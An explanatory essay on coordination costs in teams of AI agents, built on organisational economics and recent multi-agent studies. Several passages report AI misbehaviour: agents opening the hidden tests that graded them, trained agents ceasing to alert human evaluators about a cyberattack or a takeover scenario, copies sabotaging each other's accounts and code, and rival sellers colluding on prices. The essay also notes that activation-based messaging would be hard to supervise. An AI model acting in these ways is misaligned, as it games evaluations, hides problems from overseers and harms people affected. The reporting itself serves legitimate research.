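### Teams of up to 16 agents

Brooks's formula counts the pairs who might need to talk. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) measured how much agents actually communicate by recording every message and nearly every use of a file in 1,902 runs. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and most teams had two, four or eight members.

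The teams did two kinds of programming task. In one, each agent knew only part of the specification for a single function, so the team had to combine the parts. In the other, each agent wrote one or more steps of a chain, with each step using the previous step's result. Longer chains of 8 and 16 steps gave larger teams enough work.

The number of messages at first grew almost as fast as the number of pairs. In one set of runs on the shared specification, teams of two, four and eight sent an average of 6, 29 and 71 messages. On the chain, messages grew in proportion to team size raised to the power 1.92. At a power of 2, doubling the team would quadruple the messages. The power for the shared specification was 1.76 in one set of runs and 2.44 in another, with the same model and instructions.

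Part of this growth came from agents that held no part of the shared specification. It had only four parts, so half the agents in a team of eight had none, and they sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything. Most of the rest came from a single round of first contacts between agents, usually early in the run. As teams grew from two agents to eight, the average number of messages from one agent to another fell from about 3 to 1.3.

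On the 16-step chain, teams of 4, 8 and 16 agents sent an average of 21, 47 and 47 messages per run, so the total stopped growing between 8 and 16 agents. The largest teams had mostly switched from messaging one colleague at a time to messaging the whole team. Messages to a single colleague fell from 34.6 per run with 8 agents to 12.2 with 16, while messages to the whole team rose from 12.3 to 34.

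Destefanis and Aste conclude that further growth adds no messaging overhead at this size, but they count only the messages sent. A message to the whole team has 7 readers in a team of 8 and 15 in a team of 16. If agents read everything addressed to them, the teams of 8 had about 121 messages to read per run and the teams of 16 had about 522. Both this reading load and the number of pairs, which rose from 28 to 120, grew by a factor of 4.3. Reading a message takes an agent less work than writing one, but the message takes up context, which the agent reprocesses at every step. In the teams of 8 on the shared specification, this rereading came to about 10.5 million tokens per run, most of the tokens they processed.

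The number of colleagues an agent needs to deal with depends on the task. In teams of eight, the average agent stayed in contact with 5.5 of its 7 colleagues on the shared specification but only 3 on the chain, since each step in the chain mainly has to fit the steps next to it. So the formula *n*(*n* − 1)/2 gives the maximum number of working pairs, and a well-divided project can have far fewer.

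Shared files can replace many of the messages, because an agent writes a file once and any number of other agents can read it. When the experimenters required agents to coordinate through files, teams of eight wrote 42% fewer tokens on the shared specification. The combined number of messages and file operations then grew only slightly faster than the team, in proportion to team size raised to a power of 1.1 to 1.3 instead of 1.7 to 2.1. On the chain, the same rule made teams of eight write 10% more tokens, because they were already passing work along in files. It raised token use by about 70% in teams of 16, which completed the task every time with or without the rule.

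Agents in 234 runs found and opened the hidden tests that graded their work. Destefanis and Aste report that their main results hold without these runs. They also repeated the experiments on files using teams of eight that had no access to the hidden tests, and the rule again replaced most of the messages. They did not repeat the 16-agent runs this way. All the results come from one model and small, artificial tasks.

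The most serious failure occurred on an eight-step chain that produced invoices. Teams of two and four succeeded in nine out of ten runs, while teams of eight failed in all ten. The cause was always rounding. The instructions for step 7 were to pass on the tax unrounded, and those for step 8 were to round every figure once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent wrote both steps and could see both instructions. In teams of eight, a different agent wrote each step and could see only the instruction for that step. All of the teams of eight discussed rounding without settling how to do it, so the failure did not come from too little communication.

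A chain divided among eight agents has seven such boundaries, compared with three for four agents and one for two. Two correct pieces of work may not fit together at a boundary, so somebody has to be responsible for checking each one. Telling one agent that it was the coordinator did not fill this role. The other agents did not send it a larger share of their messages, and in the repeated runs with teams of eight, those with a coordinator succeeded about as often as those without.

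## How far do hierarchy and delegation hold those costs down?

Large organisations avoid most of the possible pairwise communication by appointing managers, so that each person deals mainly with one superior and a few subordinates. A hierarchy saves time only if it changes who communicates with whom, so naming a coordinator, as Destefanis and Aste did, is not enough by itself.

### What a tree saves and what it costs

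A reporting tree for *n* people has *n* − 1 links, since everyone except the person at the top has one superior. A team of 50 has 49 links, compared with 1,225 if everyone coordinates with everyone else. If each link takes half an hour a week, the average person spends about one hour a week on coordination instead of 24.5.

Managers spend much more time than average talking to colleagues. If the other 49 people all report to one manager, that manager still talks to them for 24.5 hours a week, and a manager with 80 subordinates has time for nothing else. Extra levels of management spread this load. Developers of agent teams use them too; the coding-tool company Cursor, for example, had planner agents direct worker agents.

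Extra levels also cause delay. Suppose every manager has ten subordinates, needs a minute to read each one's report, and sends a summary upward only after reading all ten:

| Workers | Levels of management | Managers | Minutes until the top manager has read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 111 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1,111 | 40 |

One manager would need almost seven days to read 10,000 reports, so the tree's 40 minutes is a large improvement. But that is still a long time for agents that finish a step in seconds, and any new instructions then have to travel back down the tree.

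Reports lose detail as they are summarized up the hierarchy. If every summary is as long as one of the reports it replaces, the manager at the top of 10,000 workers reads a thousandth as much text as they wrote. The loss is harmless if the manager only needs a total, but it can do a lot of harm if the important fact is one line in one report, like the rounding instruction that ruined the invoice programs.

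A hierarchy can also lose good ideas. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) describes a 1986 model by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz in which reviewers sometimes misjudge a project. Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. If two reviewers must both approve, 64% of the good projects and 4% of the bad ones get through. If one approval is enough, the figures are 96% and 36%. Several levels of approval therefore make sense for changes to a bank's software, but they make much less sense in a search for a proof, where missing one good idea can be worse than making many failed attempts. These figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model.

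### Radner: combining information

Economists have several theories of why hierarchies exist even when everyone shares the same goal. These theories leave aside the incentive problems of human firms, so they are easier to apply to AI copies.

*The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) treats managers as information processors with limited capacity. An efficient organisation produces its answer with as few managers and as little delay as possible. The theory covers operations such as adding numbers or finding the largest, in which a manager can replace a group of numbers with a single number without losing anything the answer requires.

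Suppose that a manager needs one period to read a number or another manager's report. Garicano and Prat compare three ways to process four numbers:

| Arrangement | Periods until the answer | Total periods of work | Periods before the next batch can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager reads all four | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two managers read two each and report to a third | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Two managers read two each, then one reads the other's report | 3 | 5 | 3 |

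The regular hierarchy in the middle row is no faster than one manager, because its top manager has nothing to do for the first two periods. Radner's fastest arrangement is in the last row, where the top manager also reads raw numbers. In the fastest arrangements for larger organisations, managers at every level also do some of the basic work, and some of them report directly to the top manager.

Adding managers brings diminishing returns. With 1,024 numbers and 32 managers, each manager first reads 32 numbers, which takes 32 periods. Half of the managers then report to the other half, and those who remain repeat this until there is one result, which takes another five periods, for a total of 37. With 512 managers, reading takes two periods and combining the results takes nine, so 16 times as many managers produce the answer only 3.4 times as fast.

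Delay matters most when the facts keep changing. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, considers a firm that continually divides a resource among its shops as their needs change. For 1,024 shops, a central office takes 14 periods, ten to add up the shops' needs in pairs and four for other calculations. If the firm groups the shops into 32 divisions of 32, each division takes only nine periods to make its own decisions. But the central office must wait for the divisions and then do nine periods of work itself, so it acts on information that is 18 periods old. Every further level would add four periods.

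Delegating to the divisions is worthwhile because most decisions then rest on newer information, even though it takes about 4% more arithmetic. Van Zandt also finds that if managers cost money, the best size for a firm falls when its environment changes faster. An orchestrator has the same problem with outdated information when its workers keep editing a program while it reads their reports. It can safely decide matters that change slowly, such as who owns which part, and leave the details to agents that can see the current files.

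### Bolton and Dewatripont: specialists and their reports

In *The firm as a communication network*, Bolton and Dewatripont (1994) assume that people need time to absorb new information. Someone who handles only one type of information gets faster at it, but somebody then has to read the specialists' reports and combine them.

Suppose a software company regularly receives batches of ten error logs and ten customer complaints. A generalist needs six minutes per item, or 120 minutes per batch. Two specialists who need five minutes per item take 100 minutes between them. Specialising saves labour if they spend less than 20 minutes per batch, in total, writing and reading the necessary reports.

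Bolton and Dewatripont conclude that efficient networks are centralised and that people should delegate only when they are overloaded. They focus mainly on how many batches an organisation can handle, so their hierarchies look more like the regular one in the table above, which takes as long as a single manager to process one batch but can start a new batch twice as often.

Copies of one model cannot become specialists through practice, because their weights stay fixed while they work, but they can specialise through their contexts. A copy that has already read the code for a database can fix the next fault without rereading all of it, whereas a new copy would have to read the code first.

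### Garicano: passing on the hard problems

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains hierarchy as a way to limit how much each worker has to learn. It would be wasteful for every worker to learn to solve rare problems, but it is also hard to work out in advance who can solve which problem. So production workers learn to deal with the common or easy problems and pass the rest to specialised problem solvers. Managers in this theory don't need a summary of everything below them, because they only see what their subordinates could not solve. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reports that early research on real organisations supports many of the theory's main predictions.

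A developer can build this kind of hierarchy from a small, cheap model and a large, expensive one. Suppose the small model costs $1 per problem and solves 80 out of 100, while the large one costs $10 and solves all of them. Sending all 100 problems to the large model costs $1,000. Trying the small model first costs $300, which is $100 for its attempts and $200 for sending the 20 it can't solve to the large model.

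This works only if the small model detects its own failures. If it wrongly marks five of those 20 problems as solved, the bill falls to $250, but five customers get wrong answers. The gain is also smaller when every agent runs the same model. The copy at the top has the same training as the others, so passing a problem upward helps only if that copy has useful information in its context or succeeds on a second attempt.

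### Avalon-M1: one model as a whole company

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model trained to play every role in a small company. One copy acts as chief executive, decides which roles the task needs, and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists. The agents share files, an archive and a message board, and any agent can read another's complete working record, including its reasoning.

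Training covered software, finance, science and other fields. Every agent received the same credit for the team's total reward, regardless of its contribution. A time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, gave the teams a reason to work in parallel. The training also penalised teams for hiring fewer specialists than their budget allowed, so they did not choose their size freely.

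On long tasks, coordination took 12% of working time in teams with a budget of one specialist, 27% with four and 30% with eight. Zarov and colleagues compared this growth with two formulas, both of which assume that each link takes a share *c* of the time of each agent it connects. If all *n* agents communicate with one another, each spends *c*(*n* − 1) of its time on coordination, which keeps rising as the team grows. A tree has only *n* − 1 links, each occupying two agents, so the average is 2*c*(*n* − 1)/*n*, which levels off at 2*c*. The tree formula explained 88% of the variation between team sizes, while the all-to-all formula fitted worse than a horizontal line.

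The tree formula fits well mainly because coordination levelled off. Other patterns could produce the same curve, so the fit does not show that the agents communicated through a tree. Specialists never spent more than about 3% of their working time dealing with the chief executive, while in teams with a budget of five to eight, the share they spent on one another rose from 4.7% to about 11.7% during training. The result also depends on counting all use of the shared archive as coordination.

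Still, teams of nine agents spent only 29% of their time on coordination, leaving as much time for the task as 6.4 agents who never had to coordinate. Teams that hardly coordinated scored below average, as did those that spent more than 40% of their time on it. Harder problems may require more coordination, so this pattern does not show that coordination itself lowered the scores.

### Leads who build

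In software projects, the share of newly hired agents with a lead role, such as Lead Engineer, rose from about 1% to 11% during training. Other specialists read the lead's working record 15 times as often as any other colleague's, and the chief executive read it 25 times as often as other specialists' records.

The leads used tools for production work twice as often as other specialists, and only 6.5% of their tool calls were for coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. Managers in Radner's theory, by contrast, spend their time summarising. The chief executive could follow the project by reading the lead's record directly. Zarov and colleagues compare this structure to the "surgical team" that Brooks recommended, in which one person does the central work and the others support it. It also partly resembles Radner's fastest arrangements, whose managers do basic work themselves.

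The teams' plans changed in the same direction. Early in training, teams assigned different components to different agents in 71% of their opening plans for software projects. By the end, they did so in 36%, while the share of plans with one main builder supported by testers and reviewers had risen from 22% to 49%. Using a single builder removes many of the places where separately written parts can fail to fit together, but it also keeps much of the work on the critical path.

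This may be one reason why larger teams did not write proportionally more code. Lines of code grew as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. Zarov and colleagues describe lines of code as a stand-in for output, since more code is not necessarily better. Many of the tasks also had a fixed target, such as rewriting an existing program. The exponent was 0.31 in tasks with a fixed specification or a single answer, and 0.66 in open-ended tasks.

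The count also leaves out the chief executive, which makes the growth look slower than it was. Going from one specialist to eight takes a company from two agents to nine, which is only a 4.5-fold increase, though 2.3 times is still much less than that. No company had more than eight specialists, so the data cannot show whether the same rule would hold for a hundred.

### Better answers or just more tokens?

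A team with a budget of eight specialists usually wrote four to eight times as many tokens as one agent, so Zarov and colleagues ran two comparisons to separate the benefit of organisation from that of extra work. In the matched-budget comparison, a single agent had to write as many tokens as the team before submitting its answer. In the other, eight agents worked separately and another copy picked one of their answers.

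| Test | One agent | Team of eight specialists | One agent with the team's tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Hard-to-find facts | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

On the 11 tests where the team beat the ordinary single agent, one agent given only the extra tokens achieved about four fifths of the gain. The separate agents scored within a point of the team on average. They did best on tests where one good attempt was enough and the selector could recognise it. The team did better on professional work that the agents could divide.

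The team's clearest advantage was speed. Writing the same number of tokens as the single agent, it reached a similar average score in about a third of the time. An olympiad proof took the team 48 minutes and the single agent 132. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from the critical path, using fixed reading and writing speeds so that delays on their own computers would not affect the results.

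Larger teams were not always better. Teams of two and four specialists scored 43.7% and 45.2% on the olympiad proofs, more than the team of eight. They also beat the team of eight on EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering problems on which agents could work for up to 12 hours. The single agent was ahead at first, while the teams were hiring and planning. After about 24 minutes, the teams of two and four overtook it, and they finished with scores of 19.2% and 19.8%, compared with 18.5% for the single agent. The team of eight never gained a lasting lead and finished at 18.1%.

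These differences on EdgeBench are small, and the training may have favoured the teams. About 90% of the training tokens came from team runs, and Zarov and colleagues lacked the resources to train a second model to work alone, using the same amount of computing. Such a model might have been a stronger baseline.

### Can models learn to organise themselves?

In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that the fixed roles in Claude Research would not last, because developers would train models to decide how many agents to start and how to divide the work. Several developers have since done so. Zarov and colleagues describe how Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 model to divide tasks among up to 100 subagents. Moonshot kept the subagents' weights fixed because it is hard to tell how much each agent contributed to a team's result, and training them all together can be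 unstable.

Avalon-M1 shows that giving every agent the same credit can also work, at least with nine agents. Zarov and colleagues are unsure whether it would work with hundreds. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a model trained to delegate work, combine results as they arrive, and stop subagents whose work is no longer needed. An orchestrator with these skills can change the plan without waiting for the slowest subagent.

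Training seems to affect whether delegation helps. Avalon-M1 did better with eight specialists than alone on 12 of 16 tests, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points. Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia developed from the same base model, did worse with eight specialists than alone on 12 of the 16. But Nemotron had not trained with the message board and hiring system, so it may have had trouble with those tools rather than with teamwork in general.

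Some models form hierarchies without training on a particular company structure. Zarov and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which 100 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 had only messaging tools. About a dozen agents became intermediate leaders on a task involving formal proofs, but the team stayed flat on a knowledge base task.

Ethan Mollick, a management professor, had expected that people would need to design agent teams carefully, much as they design companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), he says he was mistaken. When he asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for article ideas, it started three agents on its own. When he described three teams in a few sentences, it started 13 agents. In a larger example, OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, people set the goals and changed the direction once, while the agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages.

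Mollick's examples show that people can do much less of the organising, but the agents still have to spend time and tokens on it. If 10,000 agents had sent all of those messages, each would have sent an average of 270. That many agents form about 50 million pairs, so if each message had one recipient, at most about 5% of the pairs could have been in contact. OpenAI's researchers also made some of the most important decisions, such as which version of the problem each group would attempt and when to move agents between problems.

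Avalon-M1 is a better guide to the coordination overhead that remains after training. Its largest teams spent about 30% of their working time on coordination and scored little better than a single agent with the same number of tokens. A company that needs an answer quickly may accept that overhead, but one that wants the most work from a fixed number of chips would often do better with a smaller team or separate agents.

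Training agents for teamwork may also make them less likely to report problems to the people above them. Zarov and colleagues tested Avalon-M1 in a simulation where other agents urged it to join a cyberattack. It never took part, but the share of runs in which an agent alerted the human evaluators fell from 77% early in training to zero by the end. Reports to humans also became rare in a second scenario, about taking control from a human committee. In a third, about an unsafe product, they fell and then recovered. This may be because training rewarded the agents for the team's results and never for reporting problems to anyone outside the team, but the experiments did not test that explanation.

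## Do shared weights remove the coordination costs that limit human firms?

Every agent in an Avalon-M1 company runs the same weights, but the largest teams spent about 30% of their working time on coordination. Some writers expect copies to coordinate so much more easily than people that they could form organisations far larger than any firm. Whether that is plausible depends on which costs stop firms from growing and how many of them exist only because employees are different people.

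### Why firms stop growing

Coase (1937) asked in *The Nature of the Firm* why firms exist when markets can also coordinate production. He answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase, whereas an employer can tell an employee what to do next.

Coase also asked why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. His main answer was that management has diminishing returns. As a firm grows, each additional transaction costs more to organise, and managers more often put people and materials to the wrong use. The firm stops growing when doing one more thing itself would cost as much as buying it from someone else.

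Coase expected inventions like the telephone to make firms larger, because they make it cheaper to manage people in different places. He added in a footnote that the telephone would make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using the market more than the cost of organising work within the firm. AI agents could also have either effect, since they may make it cheaper both to run an organisation and to find suppliers and negotiate with them.

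Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, traced the limit on firm size to a loss of control between levels of management. If each level carries out 90% of what the level above intended, and there are four steps from the top manager to 10,000 workers, only about 66% of the workers' output serves the top manager's aims. Adding a fifth step and ten times as many workers multiplies the useful work by nine but the wage bill by ten, so at some size another level costs more than it earns.

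A later model by Calvo and a colleague showed that this limit depends on how managers supervise. If employees cannot tell when they are being monitored, the height of the hierarchy does not limit the firm's size. This kind of supervision might suit copies, because a developer can record everything they write and check any part of it later. That would deter shirking, but it would not stop instructions from losing detail as they pass down the hierarchy.

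Agency theory, which studies people who act on someone else's behalf, explains why employees might shirk. If 100 people share a firm's profits equally, someone whose extra hour of work earns the firm $100 receives only $1 of it. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published in 1992), Becker and Murphy count shirking among the costs of coordinating specialists, along with members holding out for a larger share, misleading information, and breakdowns when one person's part doesn't fit another's.

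In their model, people in larger teams can specialise more narrowly and so produce more, but each also loses more output to coordination. Suppose each member of a team of *n* produces 100 × *n*^0.2 units a day and loses 0.5 × *n* of them to coordination. Net output per member is then highest in a team of about 100, at 201 units a day. If coordination losses fell by 90%, the best size would rise to about 1,800 members, each producing a net 358 units a day.

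In both cases, a team of the best size loses a fifth of its output to coordination, because adding members is worthwhile until the extra coordination loss cancels out what a new member contributes. So a large organisation that spends a lot of time on coordination may still be very good at coordinating.

Friedrich Hayek described a cost that comes from scattered knowledge, whatever people's motives are. In a 1945 article that Becker and Murphy quote, he wrote that an economy has to use "knowledge which is not given to anyone in its totality". For example, a shopkeeper knows what local customers want, and a mechanic knows which machine is about to fail. Market prices let other people act on such facts without learning them, but a manager inside a firm usually has to collect reports or decide without knowing the facts.

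Becker and Murphy's workers start out identical, and they still have to coordinate. Closely aligned interests remove the costs of conflict but not the costs of communication. In the paper's examples, affection within families reduces shirking, which made it easier for traditional households to divide their work, while how far bees in a colony divide their work depends partly on how hard it is to communicate where the food is.

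### The argument that copies can do better

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) is about software that reproduces individual human brains and that anyone with the hardware could copy cheaply. Shulman argued that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such copies would hardly need wages or supervision to work for the common goal. He thought these groups might help to solve global coordination problems, but might also override human values.

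Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of brain emulations, or "ems". He expects all the copies of one person to form a clan, whose members trust each other more than they trust outsiders. Employers could train one em and then make many copies of it, spreading the cost of training across all of them.

Dwarkesh Patel applied the idea to AI models in his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. He argued that people pay too much attention to how intelligent a single AI might be and too little to the advantages of being digital. A firm could copy its best engineers and managers along with everything they know. Copies of the chief executive could oversee every part of the company, and the firm could combine what they learned. This would address what Coase saw as the main reason firms stop growing, the limited capacity of the people at the top.

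Trammell makes the case more cautiously. Copies can start with the same weights and contexts, and they can share code and experimental records without years of education. He expects this to produce a single large jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but says a jump is "not the same as an infinite ceiling".

Shulman and Hanson wrote about emulated people, who would have lasting interests and keep learning on the job. Copies of today's AI models get their goals from training and instructions, and their weights do not change while they work. These copies may be easier to align with each other than emulated people would be, but harder to combine after each has learned something different.

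### Why shared weights are not a shared mind

Copies with the same weights start out with the same knowledge and character, but they cannot see each other's contexts. If one copy reads that a database will move to a new server on Friday, the other does not learn about it. The second copy will keep using the old server until somebody sends it a message or it opens a file that mentions the move.

Instructions are part of the context too, so copies can have different goals. Anthropic tested this by telling three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies did not know about each other at first, but soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts to kill each other's programs and disguised their own code as a rival's.

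Shared weights did not prevent the copies from fighting, although better judgement often led them to stop. The outcome depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, and 98% of the Claude Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

### Hiring, training and a common language

Using copies almost eliminates the cost of hiring and general training. It also reduces, but does not eliminate, the effort that people would need to learn about a particular project. A developer can duplicate a working copy's context, so the new copy starts with everything the old one has read. But all of that material, relevant or not, then takes up space in the new copy's context window, which is no larger than the old one's.

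Copies also share a language from the start, including technical terms that people from different professions might use differently. They still need to settle local conventions, such as what to call a variable. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that they can do this without a leader. Agents met in random pairs and chose a name from a list, remembering only their last few meetings. Groups of up to 200 settled on one name, and large groups needed about as many rounds as small ones.

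That makes simple conventions easy to agree on. The agents that disagreed about rounding in the invoice programs had a harder problem, because each had instructions the others could not see, and a shared vocabulary did not reveal the conflict.

### Conflicting interests

A company that gives all its copies the same goal avoids many of the conflicts of interest studied in agency theory. The copies receive no share of the profits, so none of them gains by leaving the work to others. Trammell adds that AI models will presumably not be tempted to leave a laboratory and start a competitor, as human researchers sometimes do.

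Conflicts return when copies act for different people, as in the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues. The experiments compared a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with teams that had one agent per user. Both ran the same model, so the gap in their results came from dividing the users' requests among agents with separate contexts and loyalties. In one of the four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight token budget too small for all their jobs. A coordinator running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value. Teams achieved 30% when the agents could message each other and 7% when they could not.

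The teams' main problem was probably that no one set priorities for the whole group, rather than divided loyalty. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead with no jobs of its own and told it to put the most valuable jobs first. Teams of 4 and 8 then did better than the coordinator, even though every researcher kept a separate agent. A lead also improved the results of teams of 16, but did not reliably bring them up to the coordinator's level.

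The copies' interests can also differ from those of the people they work for. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood) distinguishes cooperation problems, in which agents work badly together, from control problems, in which an agent does not do what its user wants. Shared weights help mainly with cooperation. If training gives a model an aim its owner does not share, every copy will have that aim, and the copies' ability to cooperate could make the problem worse.

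Copies can even cooperate when their users would be expected to compete. Anthropic set up three to eight agents as rival sellers and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The same weights therefore produced sabotage in one experiment and collusion in another, depending on the situation the instructions created.

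### Trust and prediction

Firms spend money on references, contracts and audits partly because they cannot be sure of a stranger's honesty or skill. A copy has less reason to doubt another copy's motives if both have the same instructions, but it still has to doubt the other's facts. Paliskara and colleagues found that agents arranging group meals and trips made unsupported claims about someone in 58% of team runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5. The exact rates are uncertain because a Claude model did the judging and nobody compared its verdicts with human ones.

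Asking another copy to confirm a claim helps less than asking an independent person. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that agents that are effectively identical may share the same mistake, which makes their checks of each other's work less informative.

Copies can also predict each other well, because each can consider what it would do in the other's place. This saves communication when they need to make the same choice, but causes collisions when they need to make different ones. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 copies started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name.

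*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) offers striking evidence that copies of a model can reach agreement. A later version was published in *Science Advances* and made news in August 2026 (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). Every agent in a group ran the same model and started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw a list of everyone else's choices and chose again, with no instruction to agree.

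Most models tended to follow the majority. If *m* is the share of agents choosing option A minus the share choosing option B, the probability that an agent chooses A is approximately

*P*(*m*) = ½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function and β, which the study calls the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the crowd. Suppose 600 of 1,000 agents favour A, so that *m* = 0.2. An agent with β = 1 chooses A about 60% of the time, while one with β = 3.75 chooses it 82% of the time. In the second case, small majorities quickly grow until everyone agrees.

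A larger group needs a stronger majority force (β) to agree completely. The threshold is about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. But β tended to fall as groups grew, so most models had a maximum group size beyond which agreement became extremely slow. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

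These groups solved a much easier problem than a workforce faces. They had no right answer to find, no work to divide and no private information. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place" but do not show agents working together on complex tasks. Reaching agreement this way also requires a lot of reading. If each of 1,000 agents updates its choice once, together they read about a million entries, and that number grows with the square of the group's size.

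### Moving information between contexts

Shared weights do not reduce Hayek's knowledge problem when each copy has different information. According to Anthropic, passing context to another agent takes about as much work as acting on it, so an agent may do better to finish a short task alone than to explain it to another agent.

Agents may not use the information they are sent. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and facts known to only one agent would have reversed the decision. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17–36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Anthropic reports that more intelligent models did better on this task, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

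*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found a similar failure when only one agent had expert knowledge. Teams of four had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire or a crash on the Moon, and one agent received the experts' reasoning. Some teams were all copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku or all copies of GPT-4o-mini, and others mixed the two. After four rounds of discussion, the teams' rankings had 59% more error than the expert agent's on the yacht task and 82% more on the Moon task, even though the experimenters had told every agent which one was the expert.

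Human teams usually match their expert's performance once they know who the expert is. The AI agents that Pappu and colleagues studied tended to propose compromises instead, and teams whose members deferred to the expert did better on two of the three tasks analysed. Teams of eight did worse than teams of two or four. Compromising also gave teams some protection against bad information, because it diluted the influence of an agent instructed to sabotage the ranking.

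Pappu and colleagues also compared teams on five standard AI tests with an ideal team that always picks a correct answer if any member has one. The teams fell 6–41% short when they did not know who the expert was. When they knew which member was strongest on each question, the shortfall was 4–24%, and they beat their best single member on four of the five tests. These results are weaker evidence about copies because the teams mixed different models and were measured against an ideal.

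A medical scheduling task in *Worse Together* helps separate missing information from failure to act on it. Patients called a fully booked clinic, and each patient's agent had to find an urgent appointment by moving someone else's routine one. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded with 70% of patients, compared with 85% for the coordinator. But in 80% of the cases the teams missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, and in 57% the patient's own agent did.

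Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and make the booking before ending the call. Success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Separate contexts therefore did not prevent good results here once the agents had clear rules for using what they knew.

### Exchanging internal states instead of text

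When a copy explains something in text, it reduces a large amount of internal computation to a few words. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, but a model represents each token internally with thousands of numbers. Two copies with the same weights can exchange these numbers directly, because the numbers represent the same thing in both, while people have no way to exchange the equivalent brain states.

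In their 2025 paper *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Vignav Ramesh and Kenneth Li had models communicate through their internal states instead of text. They paused one model partway through its computation, combined its state with another model's, and let it continue. This method scored up to 27% higher than communication in text and used less than a quarter of the computing power.

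LatentMAS, a system that Jiaru Zou and colleagues introduced later in 2025, goes further by having agents do their intermediate reasoning in internal states and store those states in a shared memory for the next agent. Only the final answer has to be text. Across nine tests of mathematics, science, common sense and programming, LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than the alternatives, produced 71–84% fewer output tokens and ran about four times as fast.

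These savings are large, and they are the clearest case of shared weights giving copies an ability that human employees lack. But the experiments used fairly small models in small teams with a fixed order of work, and the accuracy figures are the best results rather than averages. Internal states also take up memory and attention in the copy that receives them, so broadcasting everything to 10,000 copies would overload them just as text would. People cannot read such messages directly, which would make the team harder to supervise.

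### Limited attention

A copy can read far faster than a person, but its context is finite and it can overlook information in it. De Marzo and colleagues' finding that the majority force weakens in larger groups may be an example. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the decline to perception. Agents recognise a large majority in a list of any length, but a small one gets harder to detect as the list grows. De Marzo and colleagues are less sure that reading is the problem, since the models did about equally well on simple counting tasks regardless of list length. They connect the decline to the social setting and the wording of the prompt.

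The timing of messages also matters. In the group meals and trips, one user always had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. In 94–99% of the teams' completed orders and bookings, someone had sent the request to the agent that finalised the order, but the message was in that agent's context at that point in only 47–67%. The other messages had arrived too late or were still waiting to be read.

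Putting one agent in charge of the checkout did not help here. When Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed Opus 5 runs with a lead agent, 47% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them unchanged. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read all its messages raised the success rate to 73%, so even agents that read quickly still need a rule that makes them read their messages.

### Deciding who does what

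Identical workers have no natural division of labour, so someone has to create one. Otherwise, each copy may leave a job to the others. When Sonnet 5 agents shared a token budget, the proportion that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16.

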